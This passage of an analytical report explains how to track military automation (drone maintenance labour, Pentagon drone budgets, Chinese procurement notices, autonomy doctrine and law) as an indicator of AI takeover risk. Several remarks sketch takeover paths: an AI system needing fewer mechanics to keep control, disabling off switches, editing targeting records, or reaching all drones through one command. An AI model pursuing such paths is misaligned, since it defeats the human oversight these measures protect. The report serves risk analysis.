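| Large drone | 10 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 14 |
| Expendable drone | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 20.2 |

The expendable drone needs only a hundredth of the fighter's maintenance hours, but it needs two thirds of the fighter's total labor and more total labor than the large drone. The hours to build should include suppliers' labor. Losses matter for large drones too. CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* found that enemies and accidents had destroyed them at a considerably higher rate than comparable crewed aircraft.

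Moving the labor to a factory gives a plotter more time, because a strike by factory workers has no effect until the stockpile runs down. The workers may also live in another country, and may not know what the plotter is doing with the drones. However, many expendable drones still need a person near the front to prepare the explosive and launch them.

### Low maintenance hours and independence from people

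Falling maintenance hours don't prove that equipment has become independent of human labor. An aircraft can need little work on average and still depend on a few specialists when something important breaks. For the Air Force's version of the F-35, the maintenance-hours figure fell by 20 percent between November 2018 and January 2022, from 6.01 to 4.79. Yet in 2023 critical failures took twice as long to fix as the requirement allowed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Struggled With Reliability, Maintainability, Availability in 2023*.

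Fleets struggle to stay ready even with full human cooperation. GAO studied 49 types of American military aircraft and found that only four met their readiness goals in most years from 2011 to 2021. Few of the others seem likely to last long without people.

How often equipment needs maintenance matters at least as much as the total labor it requires. Suppose two air forces each have 100 drones, and every drone makes one five-hour flight a day. The first fleet's drones each need 10 hours of labor after every flight, or 2 hours per flight hour. The second fleet's drones each need a 1,000-hour overhaul after every 200 flight hours, or 5 hours per flight hour. If the mechanics leave when all the drones have just been serviced, the first fleet can fly for one day and the second for 40 days, even though the second needs more labor per flight hour.

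Over a year the ranking reverses, because the first air force would need about 228 mechanics and the second about 570. An AI system trying to keep control would therefore have to win over or replace far fewer people in the first. This makes maintenance hours a fair measure of the labor needed to hold power. They are a poor measure for a coup lasting a few days, where an analyst would learn more from an exercise in which the mechanics stay home and observers count the missions flown each day until flying stops.

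## Reading budgets and procurement records

Maintenance and factory figures measure the force a country has now. To estimate what it might have in three or four years, an analyst can follow what the government is trying to buy:

1. Choose which budget lines count as uncrewed.
2. Choose a denominator, such as the whole defense budget or only the money for equipment.
3. Compare the result with earlier years, after correcting for lines that have merely moved or changed their name.
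4. Follow the money through Congress to contracts, deliveries and units that can use what they receive.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, is a good test of all four steps. The Pentagon set it up in 2025, and its director told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it was meant to unify the department's efforts on autonomous systems. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. Congress hadn't passed any of the increase by early December 2026, so someone who read only those two numbers could overestimate how fast the American military will automate.

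### Choosing the lines

Uncrewed systems are scattered across the American budget under many names. To deal with this problem, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, went through the descriptions that the armed services attach to their requests for science and technology money. For *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020), they coded which research efforts involved autonomy or AI, and what each was for.

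Reading descriptions is slow, but it catches a drone project with a title like "advanced aviation technology". The main limitation of CSET's count is that it covers early research but not purchases of finished weapons, so a successful drone would drop out of the count once the military started buying it in large numbers.

Keyword searches alone would be unreliable for the 2027 request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $50 million for a medium uncrewed ship. Its detailed table labels the ship "unmanned" and lists it under small boats, in an account for support equipment, so a search of the shipbuilding account would miss it. DAWG's name also varies. The W stands for "Working" in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill.

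Budget categories can also mislead. The Pentagon's request for DAWG was the biggest drone request in American history, but it was filed under research and development, although a large part would buy equipment. An analyst who counted only procurement accounts would have missed it. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that the department can buy items with research money but typically doesn't buy a large lot of one thing that way.

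All but $1 billion of the request is in the overview, which divides it as follows:

| Part of the request | $ billion | What it would pay for |
|---|---:|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for air, land, the sea surface and underwater |
| Counter-drone defenses | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection, including at more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and commercial transport |
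| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets autonomous systems work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Personnel, exercises and training |
| **Total** | **53.6** | |

Less than a third of this money would buy uncrewed systems. Some of it would pay for more people, since the force generation line covers the operators and planners the new systems need. Counter-drone defenses may be highly automated, but they mostly protect bases and are hard to use for seizing a capital. The lines most relevant to takeover risk are probably asset purchases and collaborative autonomy, which total $21.4 billion.

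Some budget lines combine several kinds of spending. For example, the department requested $500 million for AI projects that include cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance, and the overview doesn't divide the sum between them. An analyst can leave such a line out of a low estimate and count it in full in a high one. Another $46 billion would go to AI infrastructure such as government-owned computing centers. This infrastructure could support the software that directs uncrewed weapons, but it isn't spending on the weapons themselves, so it belongs in a separate row.

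### Choosing a denominator

The administration's whole defense request was about $1.5 trillion, so DAWG's share was:

54.6 ÷ 1,500 = 3.6 percent

DroneXL (2026) reports the same figure. The budget total includes soldiers' pay, fuel and barracks repairs, so a pay rise would lower the uncrewed share even if the military bought the same weapons. Using only procurement and research, development and testing as the denominator avoids this. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts these at $413.1 billion and $343.7 billion, or about $757 billion together.

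| What counts as uncrewed | $ billion | Share of the whole request | Share of procurement and research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asset purchases | 16.9 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Asset purchases and autonomy software | 21.4 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Everything in the overview's list except counter-drone defenses | 39.2 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| DAWG's whole request | 54.6 | 3.6% | 7.2% |

These shares cover only DAWG. The armed services also have their own drone programmes, so the full uncrewed share of the request was higher. An analyst can justify using any of these rows, as long as they use the same one every year. Switching from the first row to the last would make the share seem to triple.

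### How much of the rise is relabelling

A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all the department's uncrewed efforts. If consolidation means DAWG took over programmes that used to have their own budget lines, some of the 242-fold increase is an accounting change.

The department's earlier totals help test this. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that for fiscal 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment, or $16.5 billion in all. For fiscal 2027, officials described the $53.6 billion and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the combat drones that fly alongside fighter jets:

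(53.6 + 21) ÷ 16.5 ≈ 4.5

By this comparison, spending on drones and drone defenses would have risen about 4.5-fold, but even that may be too high. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, mentioned counter-drone technology as part of the $21 billion, while the official overview includes $14.4 billion for counter-drone technology in the $53.6 billion. If both figures include the same $14.4 billion, the increase is about 3.6-fold.

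The same totals give a rough limit on how much of the increase relabelling could explain. DAWG's request rose by $54.4 billion. If the department had moved all $16.5 billion of its 2026 money into the group, that would explain about 30 percent of the rise. The department probably moved much less, since officials still listed some large drone programmes separately.

The limit holds only if the department counted the same kinds of spending in both years. It may not have counted leased warehouses or training exercises as "autonomy" in 2026. If all $17.9 billion for logistics and force generation had also existed before under other names, relabelling would explain about 63 percent of the rise. That seems unlikely for the logistics money, which is meant to set up a new network.

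A more precise test is to find each of last year's drone programmes in the new request by its budget code and see which lines shrank. If the Navy's line for drone boats fell from $400 million to zero while DAWG's funding for them rose by the same amount, DAWG's increase was not new money. An analyst could do this for the unclassified lines in a week.

The one-year comparison is also unreliable because DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money, with the option of finishing in two, the official told Task & Purpose. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is $10.7 billion a year, less than the department sought for autonomous systems in 2026 alone. Over two years, it is $26.8 billion a year. Total spending on autonomy wouldn't necessarily fall, because the services' own spending would come on top. Most of the request looks like new money, but annual spending would rise far less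 than if DAWG spent it all in one year.

### From request to contract

A president's budget request is only a proposal. Congress normally acts on it through two kinds of law. An authorization act sets policy and recommends amounts but doesn't supply money, while an appropriations act lets the department spend. The department then obligates the money, usually by signing a contract. After that, a company has to deliver the equipment, and a unit has to learn to use it.

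| Stage | DAWG's fiscal 2027 request, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request | $54.6 billion |
| Authorization | The House bill left out the administration's extra $350 billion for defense; no final law |
| Appropriation | $1 billion in the House committee's bill and an additional $3 billion in the Senate committee's; no final law |
| Obligation, delivery, fielding | None of the increase |

About 98 percent of DAWG's money was in that extra $350 billion, which the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority, without the risk of a filibuster. Hurst told reporters that the Pentagon put DAWG's money there partly because the technology changes quickly and reconciliation allows more flexibility about when to spend.

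It was a gamble, as Breaking Defense pointed out in April. Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution that tells committees how much they may spend. The House adopted one on 22 July by 216 votes to 214, according to Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint adopted in House as Senate resists* (2026). It had room for only $60 billion in defense spending, as Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, reports. If Congress had divided that sum in the same proportions as the request, DAWG would have received about $9 billion:

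60 × 53.6 ÷ 350 ≈ 9.2

It would probably have received less, because Roll Call describes the package as focused mostly on the war with Iran. In August, Senate Republicans postponed their own budget resolution until the fall (Roll Call, *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026). They didn't vote on one before the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress starting in January.

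President Trump then pressed the Senate to pass the full $350 billion before the handover. On 18 November the Republican leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. By early December the plan appeared to have no way forward, as Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports.

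The regular appropriations process had also stalled. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, two months into the fiscal year. A temporary measure was keeping the government open until 11 December. On 3 December, Thune took a procedural step towards a package that would combine another temporary measure with the defense authorization bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the package might include new money to replace depleted munitions. Negotiators still hadn't settled the full-year defense total.

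The committee bills are the best guide to what DAWG might get. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports $1 billion for the group, the amount the Pentagon had requested through ordinary appropriations. If the Senate committee's $3 billion is added to that, the total would be $4 billion. The bills would therefore give DAWG 2 to 7 percent of its request, but still 4 to 18 times what it received the year before. An analyst who ignored the request because Congress was likely to reject most of it would have missed this growth.

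The Pentagon could also protect its spending on cheap autonomous weapons by giving up some expensive conventional ones. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that the department would consider this if reconciliation failed, according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. The uncrewed share could then rise even though the military had less to spend overall. The department needs Congress's permission for large transfers between programmes, so its requests to move money during the year are worth checking.

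Approval wouldn't have guaranteed fast spending. Congress gave the Pentagon about $150 billion through reconciliation in 2025, and almost a year later the department had obligated only 50 percent of that law's defense money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee says this was slower than with ordinary appropriations. At the same pace, DAWG would have obligated about $27 billion of its $53.6 billion in the first year.

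An analyst can find obligations in the government's public contract records, although military contracts appear there after a delay. The figure to record is the amount ordered so far, not the contract's maximum.

### Replicator

The Pentagon has already tried once to buy large numbers of autonomous weapons quickly. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, which was supposed to field thousands of "attritable" (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon requested $500 million for the programme in its fiscal 2025 budget.

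Replicator missed its target. According to a November 2025 Washington Times review cited by DroneXL, the programme "seems to have fielded only hundreds, not thousands" by the deadline. The exact number is classified, so this is weak evidence about the size of the shortfall. But if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Replicator fielded less than half what it had promised.

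An opinion article in Defense One blames persistent technical problems with the drones the programme chose and difficulty connecting them to existing command systems. Neither problem would appear in a budget table. More money might have helped with the technical problems, but buying more of the same drones would not have made them connect.

DAWG absorbed Replicator, and its request seems designed to avoid Replicator's mistakes. It includes $4.5 billion for software and integration and almost $18 billion for logistics, training and personnel. The larger request could therefore produce working units more reliably than Replicator's did. It could also fail for new reasons, because no military has tried to absorb this many autonomous systems so fast in peacetime.

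Suppose a future programme gets money for 10,000 drones. The contractor delivers 7,000 within two years, and the military issues 4,000 to units. Units that have passed an exercise with the drones hold 2,500 of those. That 2,500 is a better measure of the force's capability than the 10,000 or 7,000 an official might announce. The other 4,500 delivered drones still matter for takeover risk if they are ready to launch and a network can reach them.

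If analysts recorded these four numbers for every large programme, they could base forecasts for new ones on past results. For example, if drone programmes usually field a quarter of their funded systems within two years, a forecast should start from a quarter. Replicator is only one programme, so it cannot establish that rate.

### Chinese procurement notices

China doesn't publish its defense budget in nearly this much detail. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, used procurement notices instead. Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies post many of these publicly to find suppliers and announce contract winners. From more than 66,000 records published in 2020, the researchers identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and sorted them by purpose, such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and maintenance. They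 estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

The 343 contracts are about 0.5 percent of the records, not of spending, because a contract for one test drone counts as much as a contract for a thousand. The spending estimate is an extrapolation from public contracts, so it could be far too low if the most important purchases are secret. It could also be too high in places, because "intelligent" is a fashionable word in Chinese military writing and suppliers may attach it to ordinary software.

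Procurement notices can be more specific than budget tables. A budget line might read "unmanned systems", while in a notice the buyer may specify what the machine should do, such as recognise ships or fly in a swarm without a link to the ground. Such a requirement is evidence of the autonomy a military is seeking, but not of whether the supplier provided it.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (CSET, 2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. That is over 1,400 a year, roughly four times the 343 contracts in CSET's first study. The comparison would measure growth in Chinese purchases of military AI only if both searches had used the same websites, keywords and inclusion rules. To track change, an analyst should save copies of the notices and run one search over every year, because units can take old notices down or stop posting new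 ones.

Chinese procurement notices and American budget lines shouldn't go into one ranking, because the notices record signed contracts and the budget lines record requests for funding. Comparing Chinese and American contracts in the same categories would be fairer, although the two countries also differ in what they keep secret.

### How cheap drones distort the share

The share of spending that goes to automated weapons is a poor measure of military automation when weapon prices differ by a factor of a thousand. In its budget overview, the Department of War requests $1.7 billion for 14 F-35A fighters, or about $122 million each. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones are destroying radars worth millions. At that price, one F-35A costs as much as about 1,220 drones.

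Suppose a country buys ten fighters at that price each year. In the first year it also buys 5,000 drones at $100,000, and in the second, after the price has halved, it buys 7,500:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fighters | 10 | 10 |
| Drones | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Spending on fighters ($ million) | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| Spending on drones ($ million) | 500 | 375 |
| Drones' share of spending | 29% | 24% |

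The share falls by five percentage points while the number of drones bought rises by half. Analysts should always publish quantities alongside spending. American documents give quantities for many weapons. The same overview lists 1,000 low-cost missiles for $300 million, but it gives no number of drones where it describes DAWG's $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems.

Spending is also a poor measure of autonomy. A billion dollars could buy drones that a soldier steers all the way to the target or drones that choose targets themselves, and the budget line might be identical. The software that separates the two can be a small part of the cost. In the imaginary country described earlier, an update that made 9,400 existing drones autonomous might cost less than one fighter jet.

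Classified spending is missing as well. The department says more information about the drone money is available only at a higher classification, and it gives no public details of another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence".

A small uncrewed share is therefore poor evidence that a military depends on people. A sudden jump is more informative because it gives an analyst a reason to find out what the money is for. In DAWG's case, the figure most relevant to a coup would be the number of armed ground robots. The overview combines ground systems with aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles in one $16.9 billion figure, so outsiders can't tell even roughly how many ground systems the Pentagon wanted.

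## Reading changes in doctrine, policy and law

A military can buy weapons that choose their own targets and still forbid its crews to use them that way. Laws, department-wide policies and doctrine (the official guidance on how a force plans and fights) set these limits. These texts are easy to monitor, and many are public. They are useful as a warning only if a military usually permits the automation of a task before automating it.

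### Whether permission comes first

There are good reasons to expect policy to change before new weapons are deployed. Companies are reluctant to spend years on a weapon their customer can't use, and officers rarely train for something their manuals forbid. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), which carries a Pentagon statement, also describes a review under Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons. Senior officials conduct this review before anyone develops or deploys an autonomous weapon that isn't exempt, so approval could come years before the weapon.

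Policy documents can be a late sign that autonomous weapons exist. The US Navy had Phalanx guns by 1980, and Israel's Harpy dates from the late 1980s, but the Pentagon didn't issue the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons until 2012, about three decades after Phalanx.

Rules can also exist for years without being applied to a weapon. By 2019 the senior review was seven years old, and the Pentagon said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggests that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or officials had waived it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told civil society groups that he couldn't comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the Pentagon has used the review since.

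An order to field a system seems to predict deployment better than permission to field it. Pentagon leaders directed the Army to equip its whole force with "launched effects", small drones that soldiers launch from aircraft or vehicles, by the end of 2026. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that deliveries began early that year and had reached nearly 1,500 systems in 11 divisions by late November.

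These cases are too few to show how often permission comes first. They suggest that permission matters less for defensive weapons, which navies bought before anyone thought a special rule was necessary. Permission may be more informative about attack weapons that choose their own targets, because officials have more reason to protect themselves with written permission before approving one.

### A coding scheme

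An analyst can compare texts from different years or countries by recording the same four things about each.

| Field | What to record | Example of a shift towards automation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The rank or office, and whether it approves the weapon, the mission or each attack | A captain can approve attacks that used to need a colonel |
| Human role | In, on or out of the loop, or the exact words of any vaguer standard | "Approve" becomes "monitor" |
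| Targets and places | Objects or people, defence or attack, and where | An exemption for ships now covers bases on land |
| Who can waive | The official, the permitted reasons and how long a waiver lasts | Waivers no longer expire |

Each entry also needs a date and a status, such as a draft, an order to write a rule, a rule in force or a prediction.

Suppose a country requires a colonel to approve every drone attack on a vehicle. Under a new rule, a captain can send drones to destroy any military vehicles they find in a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours, and watch on a screen. Approval has moved to a lower rank, the captain approves a mission instead of each attack, and the human role has moved from in the loop to on the loop. Officials might mention only the change in rank. The new rule also adds limits on place and time. These are real restrictions, but they don't cancel out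 the other changes, so the analyst shouldn't combine the fields into a single score.

The table below codes three American texts: the 2023 version of the directive, the targeting doctrine of April 2026, and NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security.

| Field | Directive 3000.09 | Targeting doctrine | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | Commanders are responsible for attacks in their area | Left to an updated directive |
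| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | In the loop now, monitoring in future | People can monitor a system and correct it |
| Targets and places | No review for some supervised defence against objects | No new limits reported | None |
| Who can waive | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | No waivers reported | Agency heads, for supplier contracts only, for up to a year |

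### What the directive requires

The three reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for either research or acquisition, depending on the stage. They do not have to approve individual attacks. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. CSIS said the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

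The Pentagon said the revision left the core of the directive unchanged. Under the coding scheme, that is mostly right, because the standard of human judgment stayed the same and the reviewers barely changed. But the list of exemptions from review grew. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles and other objects, and the 2023 version added those that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This made little difference while there were few such vessels, but more weapons will be exempt as uncrewed fleets grow.

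The review also depends on someone deciding that a weapon needs it. If an armed service classifies a new drone as semi-autonomous, the senior officials may never see it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the 2023 revision came with a working group to advise on these decisions, drawn from the department's policy, technology, testing and legal offices, among others. An analyst would learn more from how many weapons the group had considered and how many it sent for review than from another revision of the text.

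### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the American armed services decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. The document isn't classified, but the latest public version dates from 2018.

According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The phrase "human in the loop", which CSIS couldn't find in Pentagon policy, now appears in doctrine, where it describes a practice the military may abandon.

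The chapter is a prediction. It doesn't authorize anyone to field a new weapon, and the directive still applies. The text also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. But officers use doctrine to plan training and argue for new equipment, so a prediction in it can help bring about what it predicts. A next version that described monitoring as normal practice would be a much stronger sign.

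When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". This could be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. But the official didn't define a critical decision. A commander can also be in charge of 340 strikes a day, roughly the American rate in the war with Iran, without having examined most of them.

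An analyst should record the statement as a claim about formal control in June 2026, not as evidence of effective control.

### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of it every year. No new version appeared to be public in early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the updated directive quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until the text appears, the correct entry in the coding scheme is an order to write a rule, with the 2023 directive still in force.

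The memorandum contains hints about the new version. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires them to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, and this describes a human on the loop. The phrase "human judgment", the central standard of the existing directive, doesn't appear in the memorandum, although this doesn't prove that the department will drop it.

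Respect for the chain of command is an imperfect safeguard against takeover. A system that reliably obeyed its commanders would not attempt a takeover of its own, but one built mainly to obey could help someone at the top of the chain seize power. The memorandum partly addresses this by defining the chain of command in terms of lawful objectives, but it does not explain who or what would judge whether an order was lawful.

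Critics object to the memorandum's vagueness. It promises rigorous oversight but doesn't name anyone to carry it out, and one expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the department asking how the new directive would protect Americans from autonomous weapons, and argued that it would put more civilians at risk. Another expert quoted in the article noted that some people think designers can build the checks into the weapon itself. A new directive based on that view could keep the words "human judgment" while requiring much less of the operator.

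Trump also rescinded a 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other American policies state the same principle, so the practice has probably not changed, but there is one fewer written barrier to changing it.

### Limits set by AI companies

A company can use contract terms to restrict how a military uses its AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which led the President to order agencies to stop using its model Claude, was partly about such terms. According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Improvements in the technology could remove the first objection but not the second.

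A fair argument against letting companies set these limits is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that a commander needs to know that software will work during a battle. Following this reasoning, NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

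The national security memorandum on AI orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads it more broadly, as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. It is debatable whether a clause against autonomous weapons counts as preventing use, though what happened to Anthropic suggests the government thinks it does.

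If it works, the rule against unapproved changes would make takeover harder, because neither a company nor an AI system that had taken over the company's servers could quietly send altered software to the whole force. But the developer may be the first to notice that its model is deceiving people, and under the memorandum the developer shouldn't be able to switch the model off by itself. Officials would have to believe the developer's warning and act on it, perhaps during a war.

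An analyst could track supplier limits by checking each AI supplier's published usage policy once a year and recording whether it forbids autonomous targeting. Published policies can differ from the terms in military contracts, so a contract would be better evidence. A supplier's ban only works if the military can't easily switch suppliers, so if seven of eight suppliers allow a use, the eighth's ban probably won't stop it.

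### Project Agincourt and the new command

Organisational changes are harder to reverse than changes in wording because they create jobs, budgets and careers. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command and set up Project Agincourt, a team that has a year to prepare the command. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

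Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the team's timetable from a memo of 30 November:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Tell the armed services to set up career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the President a choice of commander |
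| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

An analyst can compare each date with what happens and adjust the forecast for October. The third step looks vulnerable because the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, as the National Law Review notes, and Democrats take control of the Senate on 3 January.

Sources disagree about whether Congress can block the command itself. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorization in law. National Law Review is more specific and probably right that the President can create one under existing law and has to notify Congress within 60 days. The command's planned control over its own budget and purchases may need legislation. According to the November memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

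An office for uncrewed systems led by Owen West, who also runs Project Agincourt, can already coordinate investment in autonomy across the services and recommend where money should go. An indicator that counted only formal commands would miss this until October 2027. The Army has gone further, with orders to create autonomous units in aviation, armor, artillery and engineering, and to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. That term could mean launchers that drive themselves or launchers that choose targets, so it isn't clear from the term alone what role humans would have.

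A single headquarters for autonomous weapons seems to conflict with Forethought's advice that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. How serious this is depends on what the command controls. West and his deputy describe its mission as building and sustaining uncrewed capabilities for the joint force, which suggests that other commanders would give the orders in battle. But if the new command also ran the software used by every service's drones, its commander or an intruder might be able to reach all of those drones. Analysts should check the founding documents to see which units report to the commander in peacetime and who approves software updates.

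### The defense bill

Congress could replace much of this with law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense authorization bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons while insisting that people remain responsible. The bill would:

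- put the directive's review process into law
- require a way for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control
- require records of the data and logic a system used to select targets
- set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses
- forbid AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The manual controls and the records are the most useful parts for takeover risk. Much of the text follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require people to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. An AI system might try to disable the off switch, but people would have even less chance of stopping a weapon without one. Records of targeting logic would help investigators distinguish an isolated malfunction from a pattern of repeated behavior,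 provided the AI system couldn't edit them.

The bill wouldn't stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. It would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds. The tests could be less strict in practice than the law requires if few people are left to run them.

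House lawmakers added a requirement for guidelines on AI that supports or recommends the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover planning and targeting software, which the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon mostly leaves out. They could be more relevant than rules about weapons if an AI system is likely to mislead commanders before it can direct many weapons.

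None of these provisions had become law by early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Committee staff were still negotiating a joint version, including whether to keep the Senate's plan for a robotics command like Hegseth's. If they fail, both bills expire on 3 January.

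That wouldn't necessarily end the effort. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress. An analyst should mark an expired bill as not in force but keep a record of its wording, since the next draft may well start from it.

### Britain, China, Israel and the UN talks

Britain, like the United States, relies on a flexible standard. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean that a person approves each shot in a city but supervises a whole area at sea. This standard is more usable than the ministry's 2011 description of autonomous systems, but officials still decide what involvement is appropriate.

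China's position is less strict than it looks, because the ban it supported would cover very little. Under its 2018 paper for the UN talks, a weapon counted as autonomous only if it was impossible to stop once started and could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. China also publishes much less than the United States about who approves weapons or grants waivers, so those fields are largely blank. A blank isn't evidence that no rule exists, since the rule may be unpublished.

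In the third case, Israel, the Israel Defense Forces say their directives require an analyst to examine each target independently. This wording is stricter than the American standard of appropriate judgment, but the anonymous accounts of Lavender describe checks lasting 20 seconds. Ranking the three countries by their wording could put Israel first for human control, which its practice in Gaza may not support.

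Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing a plan for binding international rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Decisions require consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal.

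The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new restrictions, so all four fields in the coding scheme stay unchanged.

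Vote counts from such talks can overstate support for binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That was many more than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules soon, presumably because a state can support an "instrument" while hoping it will be voluntary.

### Changes of wording and changes of practice

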